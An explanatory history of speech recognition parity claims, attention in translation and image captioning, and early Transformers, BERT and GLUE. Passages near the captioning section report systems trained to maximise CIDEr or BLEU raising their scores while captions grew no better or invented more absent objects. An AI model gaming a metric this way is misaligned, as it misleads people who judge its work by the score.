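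The system combined many networks, and its accuracy came from several gains of similar size. With an n-gram language model, one of its convolutional networks had an error rate of 8.6% on Switchboard. Adding LSTM language models lowered this to 6.6%, and combining the network with others gave 5.8%. When the team trained the same convolutional network on 300 hours of calls instead of 2,000, its error rate with LSTM language models was 7.7% rather than 6.6%.

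The announcement surprised people who knew the field. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum wrote in a comment on the Language Log post that in the 1980s he had expected computers to understand typed sentences within a decade, but to transcribe connected speech only after 40 or 50 years, because he thought transcription would require understanding. Engineers achieved transcription before understanding, using statistics and very large amounts of data. Xuedong Huang, who announced the result for Microsoft, wrote in the same thread that he had not expected parity that year.

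### IBM's remeasurement

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) thought 5.9% seemed high for a human error rate, so they ran their own test at IBM, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They told the transcription firm Appen about the experiment. Appen picked three native speakers with good records and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. The three worked independently, taking 12 to 14 times the length of the audio, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked each version.

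| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, revised 2017 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |

Saon and colleagues took the best transcriber as the human baseline. By that standard, their own system, then the most accurate, had not reached parity on Switchboard, and parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

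Whether IBM's system matched humans on Switchboard depends on which transcriber it is compared with. Its error rate was higher than that of two of the three transcribers whose work had been checked, and slightly lower than the third's. Picking the best transcriber by their score on the test itself also makes human accuracy look slightly better than it is. The CallHome result is much clearer, because even the least accurate transcriber's unchecked draft, with an error rate of 8.7%, was better than the system's output.

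Microsoft's and IBM's estimates of human error on CallHome differ mostly because of words the transcribers left out. Microsoft's transcribers dropped the word "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber only 20 times. IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, which Stolcke and Droppo think helped with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. They also point out that IBM could have reduced human errors further, for instance by letting the transcribers confer, and ask where to draw the line on human effort. Microsoft aimed to measure ordinary professional work, while IBM's aim was closer to measuring what careful people can do.

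In August 2017 Xiong and colleagues reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. They had added another type of acoustic network and a language model that used the preceding conversation, which Microsoft's own transcribers had not been able to hear. The longer context lowered the language model's perplexity by about 15% when the earlier turns came from the recogniser's own imperfect transcript, but it cut the word error rate only from 6.8% to 6.7%. The team left CallHome, where machines were furthest behind human transcribers, for later work.

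### The errors people and machines make

Machines and people can have the same total error rate but make different kinds of mistakes. On CallHome, in Microsoft's first comparison, the machine substituted a wrong word for 6.5% of the words and omitted 3.3%. The human transcribers substituted 4.1% and omitted 6.5%. A wrong word can mislead a reader, who may not notice a missing word such as "I".

Stolcke and Droppo found that the individual errors were nonetheless much alike. People and the recogniser both mostly got short words wrong, such as "and", "it" and "was", and speakers who were hard for the machine tended to be hard for people (the correlation was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome). But the recogniser often wrote "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on, where the speaker had said "uh" to keep their turn. People rarely confused the two. The mistake added only about 0.2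 percentage points to the error rate, though it reverses the speaker's intent.

At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a correct transcript beside one made by a human and one made by a machine, and asked which of the two was the human's. Visitors got it right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most of them had some background in speech processing. They judged one utterance at a time and did not hear the audio, so the test was unlikely to reveal errors that distort the meaning of a longer conversation.

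### Shared speakers and faulty references

Saon and colleagues' second reason for denying parity was that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. A network can learn the habits of a particular voice, so the test may overstate how well machines recognize speakers they weren't trained on.

Stolcke and Droppo checked this with the four speakers who were not in the training data. Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 7.5% on them, compared with 5.9% on the others. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, also did worse on those four, with 7.7% compared with 6.0%, so the four speakers were apparently just harder to understand. That is a good argument against a large effect, although four speakers are too few to rule out a small one.

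IBM's team also tested its system on four other sets of calls that researchers had not used for more than a decade. The average error rate over all six sets was about 8%, which the team considered more realistic than 5.5%. On calls from a 2003 evaluation, the rate was 8.0%. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, had earlier compared human transcribers on calls from the same evaluation. Transcribers working very carefully disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and those working quickly disagreed on 9.6%. Disagreement between two people is not quite the same as error against a reference transcript, but by this comparison the system was more accurate than quick transcribers and less accurate than careful ones.

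The reference transcripts also contained errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a professional linguist correct them. Most of the changes concerned contractions, because a script had turned every "I'm" into "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. The corrections alone lowered the error rates of six recognisers by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. In 2017, Microsoft and IBM had been arguing over differences of less than one point. Corrected references would have changed the human scores too, so they don't settle whether people or machines were ahead, but they show that the test was too imprecise to answer that question.

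Further changes to the scoring lowered the error rate of a later IBM system, which had held the record at 4.3%, to 2.3%. Faria's team also bought four sets of human transcripts from three commercial services. Their error rates ran from 4.3% to 13.0%, and the worst mainly left words out. When the team counted only the words that each transcript contained, 98.1% of the IBM system's words were correct, compared with 97.2% to 97.5% for the human transcripts. This is stronger evidence for parity on Switchboard than anything from 2017. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, so any bias in the corrections probably favoured the human transcripts. However, the IBM system received the recordings already cut into utterances, most of the test speakers were still in its training data, and its developers had tuned its settings on the test set. Faria and colleagues also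 work for a company that makes a recogniser.

### Accents, noise and everyday calls

The Switchboard test covers only polite telephone conversations between strangers in American English. Awni Hannun, one of Deep Speech 2's developers, argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that its results could not support a claim of human-level recognition. He compared this to judging a self-driving car only by how it handles empty streets in a single town in good weather. He listed accents, background noise and several people talking at once among the unsolved problems. Deep Speech 2's scores support him on accents and noise.

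Commercial products were much less accurate than the best research systems. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three leading commercial recognisers on Switchboard and found error rates of 10.2% to 11.6%, about twice the best published scores. On 50 real call-centre conversations, the rates were 16.5% to 19.2%. The products did worst on travel bookings and telephone-company calls, which are full of dates, prices and names.

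Szymański and colleagues give two reasons for the gap on Switchboard. Researchers usually feed a recogniser one pre-cut utterance at a time and tune its language model to similar calls, whereas a commercial product has to find the speech in a whole recording and handle any subject. Faulty reference transcripts probably widened the gap, since they raised the measured error rate of every recogniser that Faria's team tested. For legal reasons, Szymański's team could not release the calls or name the vendors, so nobody can repeat the call-centre test. Their results show that Switchboard records overstated how well products worked, but not how far the products were behind human transcribers, because the team gave no human error rate for those calls.

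Beaver calls the parity claims of 2016 "an uncashed check" for many users, and in 2022 collected error rates from studies of other speakers. Commercial services had error rates of 32% to 59% on average for non-native speakers, and 14% to 18% on podcasts with native speakers. For people with speech disorders, recognisers got 78% to 89% of words wrong. These rates come from different recordings and mostly also lack a human score for comparison, but they are far too high for the transcripts to be reliable.

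Beaver also defends Microsoft's researchers, who said openly in their talks that parity on one test is not parity everywhere. They also narrowed the written claim. The journal version by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and describes the human baseline as "commercial bulk transcription". It concludes that recognisers are approaching human parity, provided they have enough training data that matches the test.

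## Attention in translation and image captioning, 2014 to 2017

CTC speech recognisers rely on letters coming in the same order as the sounds they stand for. Translation and captioning systems can't rely on a shared order, because French often orders words differently from English and a photograph has no word order. From 2014, researchers used one design, the encoder-decoder, for translation, speech and captioning. One network turns the input into vectors, and another produces the output from them. Attention, added the same year, made the design much better at long sentences. By 2015 the best machine captions scored higher than human ones on several automatic metrics, but judges still clearly preferred the human captions.

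### One vector for a whole sentence

In 2014 the standard translation programs were phrase-based. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table built from human translations, and chose the most plausible combination. Neural networks first served as a component of these programs. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues used an early encoder-decoder to score the entries in the phrase table. Their phrase-based baseline scored 33.3 on a standard English-to-French test, measured in BLEU, where 100 is a perfect match.

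In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used only neural networks to translate. Their encoder, an LSTM with four layers, reads the English sentence without producing any output. Its final state is a list of 8,000 numbers, $v$. The decoder is a second LSTM that starts from $v$ and works like any other language model. It stops when it produces an end-of-sentence token, so the translation can be longer or shorter than the original. Training on 12 million pairs of sentences took about ten days on eight graphics processors.

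Sutskever and colleagues improved their translations substantially by feeding in the English words in reverse order. BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6 and perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7. Reversal doesn't change the average distance between a word and its translation, but it puts the first English words right next to the first French ones. The researchers had no complete explanation, but believed that these short distances made it easier for the model to learn how the two languages correspond.

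A combination of five networks scored 34.81, above the phrase-based baseline but below the 37.0 scored by the best system from that year's translation competition. One clear weakness of the design was that the vector $v$ has 8,000 numbers whether the sentence has five words or fifty, so the encoder has to fit more information into the same space as sentences get longer.

### How attention works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck by keeping one vector for every source word. Their encoder has two recurrent networks, one processing the sentence forwards and the other backwards. Joining the two networks' hidden states at word $j$ gives a vector $h_j$ that describes the word and its context on both sides.

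Before producing word $i$ of the translation, the decoder makes three calculations:

$$e_{ij}=a(s_{i-1},h_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})},\qquad c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

The function $a$ is a small neural network that compares the decoder's current hidden state, $s_{i-1}$, with each source vector and gives a score $e_{ij}$ for how relevant that source word is to the next output word. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The context vector $c_i$ is the weighted average of the source vectors, and the decoder uses it to predict the next word.

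Suppose the decoder is translating "the black cat" into French. It has produced "le" and now needs "chat". The scores and the two-number vectors here are made up for illustration:

| Source word | Score | Exponential of the score | Weight | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| black | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. The first number of the context vector is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.76, and the second is 0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.33. The result, (0.76, 0.33), is closest to the vector for "cat". For the next word, "noir", the decoder computes new scores, and most of the weight should move to "black".

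The network learns which words correspond without being given labeled word pairs. Every step of the calculation is smooth, so the gradient passes through the attention weights and trains the scoring network together with the rest of the model. Attention also gives the gradient a short path from each output word to each source word, instead of a long one through every step in between. After training, the attention weights often matched what a bilingual reader would expect. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, the network put most weight on "Area" as it produced "zone", then on "Economic", and then on "European".

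Attention must compute a score for every pair of source and output words. A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation needs 400 scores, which takes little computation, but Bahdanau and colleagues warned that this requirement could limit the method on tasks with longer sequences. Transformers later applied attention within a single text as well as between two.

### Attention and sentence length

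Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same English-French data. They trained each type once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The BLEU scores were:

| System | Longest training sentence | All test sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
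| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Phrase-based | not applicable | 33.30 | 35.63 |

BLEU fell steeply on longer test sentences for networks without attention, but a network with attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no drop, even on test sentences of 50 words or more. A network with attention trained only on shorter sentences also beat the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

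In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated the beginning correctly, but its ending made the decision depend on the doctor's state of health. The network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

This comparison probably overstates how much an encoder-decoder needs attention. The network without attention had to fit each source sentence into a single vector of 1,000 numbers. Sutskever and colleagues used 8,000 numbers and reversed the source sentences, and they reported no particular trouble with long sentences. A single network of theirs scored 30.6, more than the best attention network, though it also had a larger vocabulary. A bigger vector and reversed source sentences could therefore relieve much of the problem, but attention allowed a far smaller network to handle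 long sentences.

The last column of the table also favors neural networks. Bahdanau's networks had a vocabulary of only the 30,000 most common words in each language, and this column leaves out every sentence with a rarer word. On the full test, the phrase-based system still scored almost five points higher.

### Google's translation system

Two years later Google made attention the basis of a commercial translator. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an encoder and a decoder with eight LSTM layers each. Stacks this deep are normally hard to train, so the team added each layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct route past the layer. They split rare words into common pieces, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud". Training a basic English-French model took six days on 96 graphics processors. A combination of eight models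 scored 41.16 BLEU on the test where Sutskever's five networks had scored 34.81.

Google also asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For each language pair they rated 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, translated by Google's old phrase-based system, its new system and people:

| Translation | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
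|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

These percentages measure how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. Wu and colleagues summarised the results as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%, but the new system's shortfall from a perfect score of 6 was only 25% to 49% smaller than the old system's.

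The progress was real, but the test was easy for machines. Wu and colleagues describe the test sentences as relatively simple and isolated, and they had not yet tested longer passages or especially difficult cases. They also note that raters did not always fully understand a sentence out of context. Human translations averaged only about 5, which suggests that some ratings were unreliable or that the translators varied in skill.

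The team also tried training the network to raise BLEU directly, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn a higher reward. On the English-French test, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The sample of 500 sentences may have been too small to show a slight improvement. Google left this step out of the models it compared with human translators on its own data.

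### Attention applied to sound

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) replaced CTC with an attention-based encoder-decoder. The encoder, or listener, turns the recording into vectors. The decoder, or speller, produces the transcript one character at a time. Each character depends on the sound and, unlike in CTC, on all the earlier characters. The system needs no pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov model.

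Recordings are much longer inputs than sentences. Five seconds of speech has 500 slices, too many for attention to handle well. The listener is therefore shaped like a pyramid. Each of its top three layers joins neighbouring vectors in pairs, which halves their number, so the speller has to weigh only about 62 vectors instead of 500. Error rates were still much higher after a month of training when the pyramid was left out. A network without attention memorised the training transcripts and made little use of the sound.

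Chan and colleagues trained the system on three million Google voice searches, about 2,000 hours of speech, and added artificial noise to create more training material. They compared it with Google's best conventional recogniser, a hybrid of neural networks and a hidden Markov model:

| Recogniser | WER, clean speech | WER, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Listen, Attend and Spell | 14.1% | 16.5% |
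| Listen, Attend and Spell, with a separate language model | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| Best conventional recogniser | 8.0% | 8.9% |

The new design was simpler but clearly less accurate. It missed words in long searches and, more surprisingly, did badly on searches of one or two words. The separate language model helped by re-ranking the system's 32 best candidates for each search. Always picking the best of those candidates would have given an error rate of 4.3%, so the system often had a better transcript on its list than the one it chose.

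In one search, a caller said "triple a", and the speller's candidates included both "aaa" and "triple a", although it had seen this pronunciation of "aaa" only once in training. It also proposed "xxx", which sounds nothing like "triple a". Chan and colleagues suspected that the speller had learned to associate "triple" with "xxx", a very common phrase in the training data. Captioning systems made similar mistakes, producing familiar word combinations that did not match the input.

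### Captions from one image vector

Before 2014, most captioning programs filled sentence templates with the names of detected objects or adapted the caption of a similar photograph. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) treated captioning as translation from an image into English. It replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The network's first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects and whole objects.

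Google's team took a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs and removed its final layer. The remaining layers turned each photograph into a vector, which an LSTM used to write a caption. The LSTM received this vector only once, before the first word. When it received the vector at every step, it fitted noise in the training photographs and wrote worse captions.

On one test set, the system raised the best BLEU score for single words from 25 to 59, against about 69 for people. Part of this gain came from the convolutional network, since the earlier record-holder had not used image features from deep learning. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), a longer version of the study, also reports ratings by people, on a scale from 1 for an unrelated caption to 4 for one without errors. On the Flickr8k test set, the machine captions came close to the human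 ones on single-word BLEU, at 63 against 70, but raters gave them an average of only 2.37, against 3.89 for the human captions.

### Phrases, regions and attention maps

A single image vector does not record which part of the photograph a word refers to. Training captions don't say either: a caption may mention a cat and a wooden table without marking where they are. Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, trained a model to work out these links. An object detector picks 19 regions of the photograph, and the whole image serves as a twentieth. A convolutional network turns each region into a vector $v_i$, and a two-way recurrent network turns each word of the caption into a vector $s_t$ of the same length. The match between image $k$ and caption $l$ is

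$$S_{kl}=\sum_{t}\max_i\; v_i\cdot s_t$$

so each word counts only with the region that suits it best. Training pushes the score of every true pair of image and caption at least 1 above the scores of mismatched pairs. The word "cat" can raise the right captions' scores only if its vector resembles those of regions with cats, so the model learns the links without anyone drawing them.

If each word were matched separately to its best region, neighbouring words would often end up in different regions. Karpathy and Li therefore added a bonus for adjacent words that share a region, which produced whole phrases such as "wooden table". They then trained a recurrent network on these phrases and regions so that it could describe parts of a photograph as well as the whole.

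In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) used attention instead of an object detector. They took image vectors from an earlier layer of the convolutional network, where each vector still corresponds to a particular location in the image. Before generating each word, the decoder scores the locations and converts the scores to weights with a softmax, as in translation.

Xu and colleagues tried two versions of attention. In "soft" attention, the decoder receives a weighted average of all image locations, and ordinary training works. In "hard" attention, it picks one location at random, using the weights as probabilities. Gradients cannot pass through a random choice, so training has to use reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to more probable captions. They also added a penalty to soft attention for covering the image unevenly over the course of a caption,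 which raised BLEU and made the captions more descriptive.

The weights can be drawn over the photograph as a map that is bright where the weight is high. Many of the published maps are bright on the object that the current word names. Xu and colleagues also published maps for mistaken captions, such as "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", to help explain the errors. A map shows only which parts of the image went into the average, so it doesn't prove that the network chose the word because of them.

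A later experiment suggests that attention contributed less to captioning than the maps imply. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) removed parts of an attention-based captioner in stages and retrained it each time. The full model had a CIDEr score of 103.4, on a scale where 100 equals 1.0 in some other studies, and named an absent object in 10.8% of captions. Replacing attention with a plain average of all locations lowered CIDEr to 99.7 and raised the share of captions with an absent object to 14.2%. Without location-by-location image features, CIDEr fell to 81.3 and the share rose to 25.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the location-by-location features, with a smaller improvement from attention.

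### The 2015 COCO challenge

In spring 2015 the organisers of COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 photographs with five human captions each, held a public captioning contest. Google's team entered an improved Show and Tell system. Some of the improvement had little to do with how well the system analysed photographs. For instance, extending only 3 candidate sentences in parallel instead of 20 raised BLEU by two points, as much as a better image network did.

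Vinyals and colleagues report these automatic scores, in which BLEU-4 is ordinary BLEU and ROUGE is another measure of word overlap:

| Captions | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.943 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.309 |
| Fifth-best system | 0.886 | 0.238 | 0.524 | 0.302 |
| People | 0.854 | 0.252 | 0.484 | 0.217 |

The best system beat people on all four metrics, though by very little on METEOR. People came only eighth by CIDEr, the metric that the organisers used for the ranking. Human judges then assessed 15 entries and a set of human captions. Google and a team from Microsoft Research shared first place among the machines:

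| Judges' assessment | Google | Microsoft Research | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as a human caption | 27.3% | 26.8% | 63.8% |
| Taken for a human caption | 31.7% | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Detail, 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 2.66 | 3.43 |

People's captions were more than twice as likely as the machines' to pass either of the first two tests. Judges found the machine captions mostly correct but short of detail. Judged by CIDEr alone, machines had overtaken people at captioning in 2015.

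The automatic metrics went wrong partly because they reward the most common wording. Suppose 60% of people describing a photograph write "dog", 25% write "puppy" and 15% write "terrier", all correctly. A machine that always writes "dog" matches a randomly chosen human caption 60% of the time. A person who chooses words in the same proportions as everyone else matches one only 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time. The machine scores higher without understanding the photograph any better, and a person who writes the more precise "terrier" matches only 15% of the time.

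Captioning systems can easily exploit this. Training raises the probability of typical captions, and the search for the most probable sentence then favours stock phrases. Before the contest, 80% of the top captions from Google's system were word-for-word copies of sentences in its training data. When the search kept fewer candidate sentences, the figure fell to 60% and the automatic scores rose, so copying whole sentences was not what earned high scores. The captions that weren't copies could still be new combinations of familiar phrases.

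Some metrics were less misleading than others. CIDEr, which gives common phrases less weight, ranked human captions 6th of 16 when it had 40 reference captions per photograph. BLEU-4 ranked them 13th and METEOR ranked them 3rd. The judges ranked human captions first, but none of the metrics did.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Rohrbach and colleagues examined a more serious fault, captions that mention objects that aren't in the image. They measured it with CHAIR, which checks a caption against a list of the objects in the image. The list comes from human captions and from outlines people drew around objects. One version of CHAIR gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and the other gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent.

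The captioners tested named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. The most common was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting". Given a photograph of a cat, a captioner could mention a laptop that was not there. One leading model's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test photographs showed combinations of objects that had not occurred together in training.

To find the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues trained an image model to predict objects from the image alone and a language model to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One captioner described a plate of broccoli "and a fork", though there was no fork. The language model predicted "fork" as a likely next word, but the image model did not predict a fork. The captioners that invented the most objects tended to make errors of this kind, while the more reliable ones made errors that the image model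 also made.

The standard metrics barely reflect this fault. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, a caption that added a non-existent bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption had 0.54. Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the model.

Researchers had also begun to train captioners to maximise CIDEr. This raised the score of all five models that Rohrbach's team compared, but invented objects became more common in three of them, stayed level in one and became rarer in one. In the worst case, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Another group had trained a captioner to produce sentences that a second network could not distinguish from human-written ones. This lowered its CIDEr score from 100.4 to 79.3 and its rate of invented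 objects from 10.7% to 8.2%, and people had judged its captions about as good as before. Google's experiment with BLEU had also raised a score without any gain that human raters noticed, but in captioning the score could rise while the captions became less accurate.

CHAIR also has limits. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to 80 kinds of object, so it misses wrong colours, numbers and actions, and a caption that mentions very little can score well. Combining it with CIDEr did raise the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32, but that is still low. Researchers continue to use CHAIR for newer models. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed image descriptions of up to 512 tokens, whereas captions in Rohrbach's study were typically nine words long.

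## Transformers and pretrained language models, 2017 to 2020

In the translation systems of 2014 to 2016, attention connected two recurrent networks that processed text one token at a time. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the Transformer, which kept attention but removed the recurrent networks. It was much faster to train, and the largest Transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. A single model could now be adapted to many tasks. In 2019 one such model passed the human baseline on the leading test of language understanding, though other tests showed that these models relied partly on shortcuts.

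### Self-attention

The Transformer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its main component is self-attention, which applies attention within a single text. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, and the better the match, the more weight that token's value gets. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

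$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains one score for every pair of tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector. As in translation, softmax turns the scores into weights, and each token's new vector is the weighted average of the values.

In the sentence "The dog ignored the ball because it was tired", the query for "it" might score 24 with "dog", 8 with "ball" and 0 with "because". If keys have 64 numbers, the scores are divided by √64, which gives 3, 1 and 0. If these were the only words, the weights would be 84%, 11% and 4%, so the new vector for "it" would consist mostly of information about the dog. Without the division, "dog" would get almost exactly 100%. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradient almost disappears and the network can hardly learn.

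A single weighted average can blur different relations between words, so each layer runs eight attention calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices. Using only one calculation lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points. Each layer then passes every token's vector through a small ordinary neural network. Attention by itself ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector for position to each token's vector.

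### Why Transformers train faster

For a text of $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers per vector, Vaswani and colleagues compare one layer of each kind as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| | Self-attention | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in sequence | 1 | $n$ |
| Longest path between two tokens | 1 | $n$ |
| Arithmetic operations | $n^2 d$ | $n d^2$ |

A recurrent layer needs 1,000 successive steps to process a text of 1,000 tokens, because each hidden state depends on the one before. Self-attention processes all 1,000 tokens at once. In training, the whole text is already known, so the program can compute every next-token prediction at the same time. For each prediction, the program sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The trained model still generates text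 one token at a time.

The short path helps with vanishing gradients, because self-attention connects any two words directly, however far apart they are.

With 512 numbers per vector, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but four times as many for a text of 2,048. At either length, a graphics processor can carry out the operations of self-attention in parallel, whereas a recurrent network has to finish each step before starting the next, which leaves much of the processor idle. Researchers with more processors could therefore train larger models on more text without waiting proportionally longer.

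### Translation scores and training cost

Vaswani and colleagues tested a base model and a big model on the standard translation tests from 2014. They also estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training:

| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training compute, German | Training compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, one model | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
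| Google's LSTM system, several models | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base Transformer trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors, and the big version trained for three and a half days. In English-to-German translation, even the base model beat all earlier systems, using about a seventh of the training compute of a single LSTM model.

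The French result is better evidence of reduced compute than of improved translation. The big Transformer needed about a fiftieth of the compute of Google's combined LSTM models but scored only 0.6 points higher, and one passage of the paper gives its score as 41.0 instead of 41.8. Human raters in Google's earlier experiment had not noticed a gain of about that size, and Vaswani and colleagues reported no human ratings.

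### Pretraining on unlabelled text

Training a network for a new task used to require many labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. In pretraining, the network first learns from unlabelled text, which is far more plentiful, by doing a task whose answers are in the text itself. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to the new task with a shorter round of training on labelled examples.

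The American company OpenAI did this in 2018 with GPT, a 12-layer Transformer that learned to predict the next token. Predicting well requires learning patterns such as facts, to complete "The capital of France is", and grammar, to choose the right verb form after "The keys that she left on the table". Adapting a model that has learned such patterns to a new task requires only a small new output layer and some adjustment of its existing weights.

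GPT uses only the words to the left of the one it predicts. BERT, a Google model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is a Transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In "She closed the ___ because of the noise", the words after the gap help to identify "window" or "door". The training program picks 15% of the tokens for prediction. Because the mask symbol never appears in the tasks the model is later used for, the program masks only 80% of these tokens, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

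Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They stressed the need to train on whole documents rather than shuffled sentences like those in the One Billion Word Benchmark. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, and versions of the same model set records on 11 tasks.

Devlin and colleagues tested the value of context on both sides by training a left-to-right version on the same text. It scored 77.8 at finding answers to questions in Wikipedia passages, compared with 87.9 for the version that filled in masked words. (The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.) The two were almost equal at judging film reviews, scoring 92.1% and 92.6%. However, a model trained to fill gaps does not directly give the next-token probabilities needed to write text, so GPT's method remained the natural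 choice for generation.

Larger models did better even on tasks with few labelled examples. On a paraphrase test with 3,600 training examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a 3-layer version of BERT to 87.8% with the 24-layer version, which has 340 million parameters. Without pretraining, a network that large could easily have memorised such a small training set.

### GLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English-language tasks into one benchmark. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The overall score is the average of the task scores.

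| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best model at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | Best model, a variant of BERT | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | Human baseline | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | Best model | 88.4 |

Models passed the human baseline within 15 months of GLUE's launch, and about six weeks after Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured it in *Human vs. Muppet*. Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 65% right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and the majority answer counted.

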